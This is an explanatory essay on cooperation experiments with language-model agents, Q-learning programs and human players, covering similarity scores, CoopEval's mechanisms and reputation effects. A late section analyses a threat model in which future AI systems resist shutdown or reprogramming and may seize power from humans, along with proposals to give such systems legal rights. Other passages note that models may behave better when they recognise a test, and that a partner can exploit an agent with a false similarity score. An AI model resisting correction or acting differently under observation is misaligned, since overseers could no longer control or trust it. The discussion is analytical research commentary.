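Reasoning from similarity doesn't require either the agent or its operator to have anything to lose. It also suits software better than people, since two agents may run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models cooperate in a single play when they learn how similar their partner is.

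Nine models were given a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, with ten decisions recorded at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect. Causal decision theory likewise recommends defecting, even against an exact copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

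Many of the models took the score to be the probability that the partner would make the same choice. They then had to guess what a partner who didn't match would do. Most assumed that he would defect, and a few assumed he would do the opposite of what they did. The guess makes a large difference to how high the score must be before cooperating pays:

| A partner who doesn't match | Game A | Game B |
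|---|---|---|
| **Does the opposite** | 71% | 80% |
| **Defects** | 33% | 67% |
| **Cooperates** | 50% | 50% |

Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe this reasoning. A player who considers changing strategy expects the partner to make the same change with probability b and otherwise not to change. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, while at b = 1 the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for both.

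In Game B, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind if b is at least 1/2, and mutual defection is one if b is at most 2/3, so either outcome is possible between these values. In Game A, mutual cooperation requires b to be at least 2/3. At lower values a player would gain by defecting occasionally, because he gains 2 from each defection and loses 3 from the partner's matching defection.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't cooperating out of concern for the partner. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was common throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Arguments about the players' total welfare were mostly absent. Fischer's experiments with people couldn't separate prediction from concern in this way. However, a model's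 written reasoning may not determine its choice.

The models' choices depended much less on where the score came from. When Kundu and colleagues calculated it from the models' answers to standard tests, the subject of the test hardly mattered. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated the other model as very similar.

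This is risky for the operator. In Game B, an agent that cooperates because of a false score of 90% gets −3 against a partner that always defects, and it can't punish that partner in a single play. A cheat would only need to supply a false score or write reasoning that sounds familiar. Similarity therefore needs an independent check at least as much as source code does.

### Four mechanisms compared

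Most ways to sustain cooperation give an agent a reason to cooperate even with a partner unlike itself. Tewolde and colleagues compared four of them in *CoopEval*, using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

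The models played four games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so g and l are both 1. The second was a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and have a reason to undercut each other until both name $2. The third was a trust game in which both players move at the same time, and the fourth was a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to contribute.

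All the newer models defected almost every time when nothing was added to the games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. In *CoopEval*, the newer models that didn't reason step by step defected too, so step-by-step reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

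Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners changed every round. In one version players saw only the partner's recent games, and in the other they also saw the games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- With mediation, players could delegate their choice to a mediator that followed a published plan.
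- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted on which proposals they approved of, and they then played under the winner. These are the average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

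| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's games only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, earlier partners' games too** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers calculated what would happen if models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Nobody retrained the models, so only their shares of the population changed. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that cooperated badly, and nearly all the losses disappeared.

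Selection of this kind is roughly what happens when operators switch to whichever model earns them the most. The result is encouraging because it suggests that, with the right mechanism in place, operators who care only about their own earnings would end up with cooperative agents. But the calculation includes only six general-purpose models, so we can't tell from it what would happen if someone built an agent specifically to exploit the others.

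Payoffs can also be divided unequally even when their average is high. Under contracts, with all six models equally common, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if every model had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. In real transactions, the operators of Claude and GPT-4o would have paid for the other models' gains.

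Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time. The contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. A single good proposal was often enough, since everyone could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen had more trouble with delegation, often failing to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them.

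But the experiment made commitment easier than it would be outside the laboratory. The software carried out every contract exactly as written, and the players paid each other in points that they couldn't hide or withhold. Contracts between real agents would need an operator to back them with money and someone to check what the agents did.

### Why reputation did badly

Cooperation weakened considerably when partners changed. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so a bad record had consequences. Strangely, they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record, so an agent gained little by earning a good record.

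In the prisoner's dilemma, longer records and a higher chance of another round were each associated with less cooperation, although both should make reputation more effective. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that it matters how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas an agent has to interpret a list of past games. The models also had no way to agree on when defection was justified, and in their reasoning they expressed far more uncertainty about other players under reputation than under the other mechanisms.

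The choice of game may be part of the reason the models did not cooperate more. Under Heller and Mohlin's conditions, the temptation must be less than either the exposure to exploitation or half of R − S, depending on which past acts players see. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, all three quantities equal 1, so the game narrowly fails both conditions. Lowering S from 0 to −1 would satisfy both, and it would be worth testing whether the models then cooperate more.

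This can't be the full explanation, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under both versions of reputation. Their proof doesn't include the few committed types who upset cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model. GPT-4o often chose at random even when it had identified the better action, which may have upset cooperation here in a similar way.

People may find reputation easier to use. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and others in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. The comparison is loose because the experiment used a different game and its participants repaid help by helping someone else. Tewolde and colleagues also warn against treating the ranking as final, since *CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

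Findings differ on how language models behave under direct reciprocity. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Fontana and others (2025) found that earlier models were unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and retaliated less than people do. The newer models in *CoopEval* retaliated readily, at least when partners changed. Raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference under repetition in *CoopEval*, and Tewolde and colleagues note the same insensitivity in earlier work. A model that cooperates just as often when future rounds are less likely may be following a familiar pattern instead of calculating what it has to lose.

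### Algorithms that learn from payoffs

Simpler programs that learn only from their own payoffs do respond to the value of the future. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied *Q-learning*, a basic method of learning by trial and error, in *Algorithmic Cooperation*. The program estimates the long-run payoff from each action in each situation, which here means what both players did in the last one, two or three rounds. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. After each round, it adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received plus δ times the best estimate for the next situation.

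The researchers used the same payoffs as Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and R = 32, 40 or 48), with δ between 0.5 and 0.95. Two programs trained against each other until neither had changed its strategy for a billion rounds, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings. They compared the results with earlier experiments on people and with new sessions they ran, in which 240 people played at the higher values of δ.

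The programs never cooperated where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, and hardly ever where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Risk dominance made cooperation more likely, but didn't guarantee it. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk dominant, the programs cooperated less than 3% of the time, compared with about 60% for people.

This is how many percentage points more people cooperated than programs with a one-round memory, when R was 40:

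| δ | Programs that explored little | Programs that explored a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 27 | −2 |

People therefore cooperated much more than the programs in the harder conditions, but programs that explored a lot cooperated about as much as people when the future was worth the most. With longer memories, these programs cooperated more than people at δ = 0.95. Operators choose how much a program explores, so two companies that use the same method in the same market could get very different results.

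The programs also sustained cooperation differently from people, who commonly use grim trigger. The programs hardly ever learned that strategy. Some learned tit for tat, and many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection for only one round. That punishment is too mild to deter defection in Games A and B. With R = 40, however, a defector gains 10 and then loses 15 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection when δ is at least 2/3.

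Other programs learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round. Two programs with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever. Either could gain by defecting when the other cooperates, so they aren't in equilibrium. Programs learn this strategy when both happen to try cooperating after a long run of mutual defection and the higher payoff reinforces the change.

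Kasberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with ChatGPT. It cooperated about as often as people at moderate values of R and δ, but changing either had little effect on its behaviour. This agrees with the later results from *CoopEval*, although that paper tested different models. We therefore shouldn't expect a condition that predicts one kind of artificial agent's behaviour to predict another's.

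### People playing against algorithms

People cooperate less with machines than with other people, even when the machines act like people. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, recruited 1,847 people online to play ten repeated games each. Some played against other people, some against an algorithm that imitated those people's choices, and the rest against an algorithm trained to maximise its own payoff against the first algorithm. All participants knew which kind of opponent they had.

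The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which puts the equilibrium threshold at 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.583. After the first three games, these are the shares of people who cooperated in the first round:

| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another person** | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| **Algorithm that imitates people** | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| **Algorithm that maximises its payoff** | 10% | 8% | 57% |

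The payoff-maximising algorithm always opened by defecting at the two lower values of δ and always opened by cooperating at 0.85. This matches the prediction of the risk-dominance threshold, which nobody had programmed into the algorithm. Three values of δ are too few to show exactly where the algorithm would switch, but δ = 0.55 is a good test because the algorithm defected there even though cooperation is an equilibrium.

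Since the imitator behaved much as people did, the lower cooperation rates in its games must come from people's attitude to playing a machine. One likely reason is that, even to participants who care about other people, cheating it didn't seem to hurt anyone. The money the algorithms earned stayed in the experimenters' budget, and the instructions didn't mention what would happen to it. People might cooperate more if they knew the earnings went to an operator they could identify, but this experiment didn't test that.

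Given this attitude, nobody in the experiment would have gained by letting the payoff-maximising algorithm play for them against human partners. At δ = 0.85, the algorithm averaged 56 points while its human opponents averaged 87, because it opened by cooperating and many of them took advantage. People who played other people averaged 70. At the lower values of δ, the algorithm did better than its opponents, with 47 and 45 points against their 37, but it still earned less than people did when they played each other.

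### Giving AI systems something to lose

Operators can post bonds and pay fines for agents they control. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma with future systems that might pursue their own goals and resist control, and that giving these systems some legal rights could get both sides out of it.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, models humans and an AI system as players in a game. Humans can try to shut down or reprogram the AI system, the AI system can try to disempower humans permanently, and either side can instead leave the other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Both get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. These are Game A's payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

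Salib and Goldstein explain why the payoffs might look like this. A company owns everything its AI system produces, so it loses money whenever the system pursues other goals. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't achieve its own goals after the company shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives humans another reason to act first.

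They don't think that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would help. A system that expects humans to shut it down even if it behaves well has nothing further to lose by behaving badly, so it is hardly vulnerable to retaliation.

They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and it would benefit the systems only at humans' expense. They propose instead that AI systems be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can.

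A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary trade, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Courts could enforce each of these small deals. An attack by either side would end all future deals, so the prospect of future trade would act as a bond, which neither side could otherwise post.

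Their argument can be tested on Game A. Suppose peace lets the two sides trade, and all future trade is worth V to each. Mutual peace is then worth 3 + V to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5. Peace is an equilibrium if V is at least 2, the size of the temptation to attack. If trade is worth 0.5 a year, starting now, and has a 90% chance of continuing each year, V is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which is more than enough.

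But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above 1/(V − 1):

| Value of future trade to each side | Required chance that the other stays peaceful |
|---|---|
| **2** | 100% |
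| **3** | 50% |
| **5** | 25% |
| **11** | 10% |

The proposal is therefore most convincing if trade is extremely valuable, as Salib and Goldstein expect it to be. They also argue that law can help people and AI systems coordinate by giving both sides the same expectations, which is useful in a stag hunt.

The weakest premise is that humans will continue to have enough to offer. Salib and Goldstein defend it with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either earning 100 from research or repairing its own machines. Even if a human needs five hours for the repair, the system gains by paying her anything less than 100 to do it. So humans could remain useful even after AI systems become better than them at everything.

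This shows that V can stay above zero, but peace requires it to stay above the temptation. An AI system that could seize all the land and power stations might gain more by doing so than by paying people to make repairs. If both sides could see that human work would soon be worth very little, they would also face a problem like that of players who know which round is last, and humans would have a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems because a much stronger one might not need humans or have any reason to fear them.

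Rights might also increase the temptation. A system that owns property could buy computing power or equipment that would help it attack. If this raised its payoff for a successful attack from 5 to 6, future trade would have to be worth 3 instead of 2.

Humans could also take the rights away. Salib and Goldstein say that humans can't credibly promise to keep respecting a right not to be shut down, and the same doubt applies to property rights. Their reply has to be that humans would lose too much trade by breaking the promise. That is reasonable if a single decision-maker bears the loss. But if the system had property rights, the company that owns it would give up most of what the system earns, while everybody would share the benefits of peace. The company would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against these rights or evade them.

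*From Conflict to Coexistence* makes the related criticism that the first such system would face particular companies and governments with different interests. The draft also considers the case where the two sides already depend on each other economically. With moderate dependence, the AI system's payoff is 4,000 for attacking peaceful humans and 3,500 for mutual peace, so it still attacks, and humans do best to attack too. With deep dependence, its payoff is only 3,000 for attacking peaceful humans and 4,000 for mutual peace.

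The second case is another stag hunt. With the draft's figures, the AI system should stay peaceful if it thinks humans are more than one-third likely to do so, and humans should stay peaceful if they think the AI system is more than 20% likely to. Neither case involves legal rights, so dependence alone might give an AI system enough to lose. But all these payoffs are invented to illustrate an argument. We can use them to see which quantities matter, such as the value of trade and the gain from a successful attack, but not how large they would be.

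### From games to deployed agents

The experiments measure real behaviour, but critics argue that simple games with current language models predict little about how advanced agents will behave when deployed. Deployed agents seldom see a payoff table. They may have to work out whether a task involves a conflict of interest, what the other side wants, and which actions count as cooperating.

Language models are also sensitive to irrelevant details. Some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated considerably less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar, even though the information was the same. The prisoner's dilemma is well known and almost certainly appears in models' training data, so they may repeat a standard answer that they wouldn't apply to an unfamiliar business problem. *CoopEval* offers some evidence for this, since its models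 did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

A model may cooperate because it isn't good enough at pursuing its own interests. GPT-4o looked like the most cooperative model in single plays, but it often cooperated because it was choosing at random. A more capable successor might notice that it does better by defecting. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, especially when the test looks nothing like their usual work.

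Researchers could instead study separate traits, such as whether an agent keeps a promise when it would benefit from breaking it, how well it judges a partner's honesty, and whether it resists exploitation. They could measure each trait with many tasks, including some that are hard to recognise as tests, and then use games to check whether agents with particular traits cooperate as expected. However, a list of traits may leave out the one that matters.

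The criticism applies more strongly to the ranking of mechanisms, which depends on how the researchers implemented each one, than to the finding that newer models defect in a single play. That finding is fairly robust, since it appeared in four different games and again in the similarity study. No operator lost anything because of a model's choices in these experiments. A more realistic test would give agents ordinary purchasing work, let them break promises without announcing it, and vary whether the agent's score, its operator's deposit or nothing was at stake.
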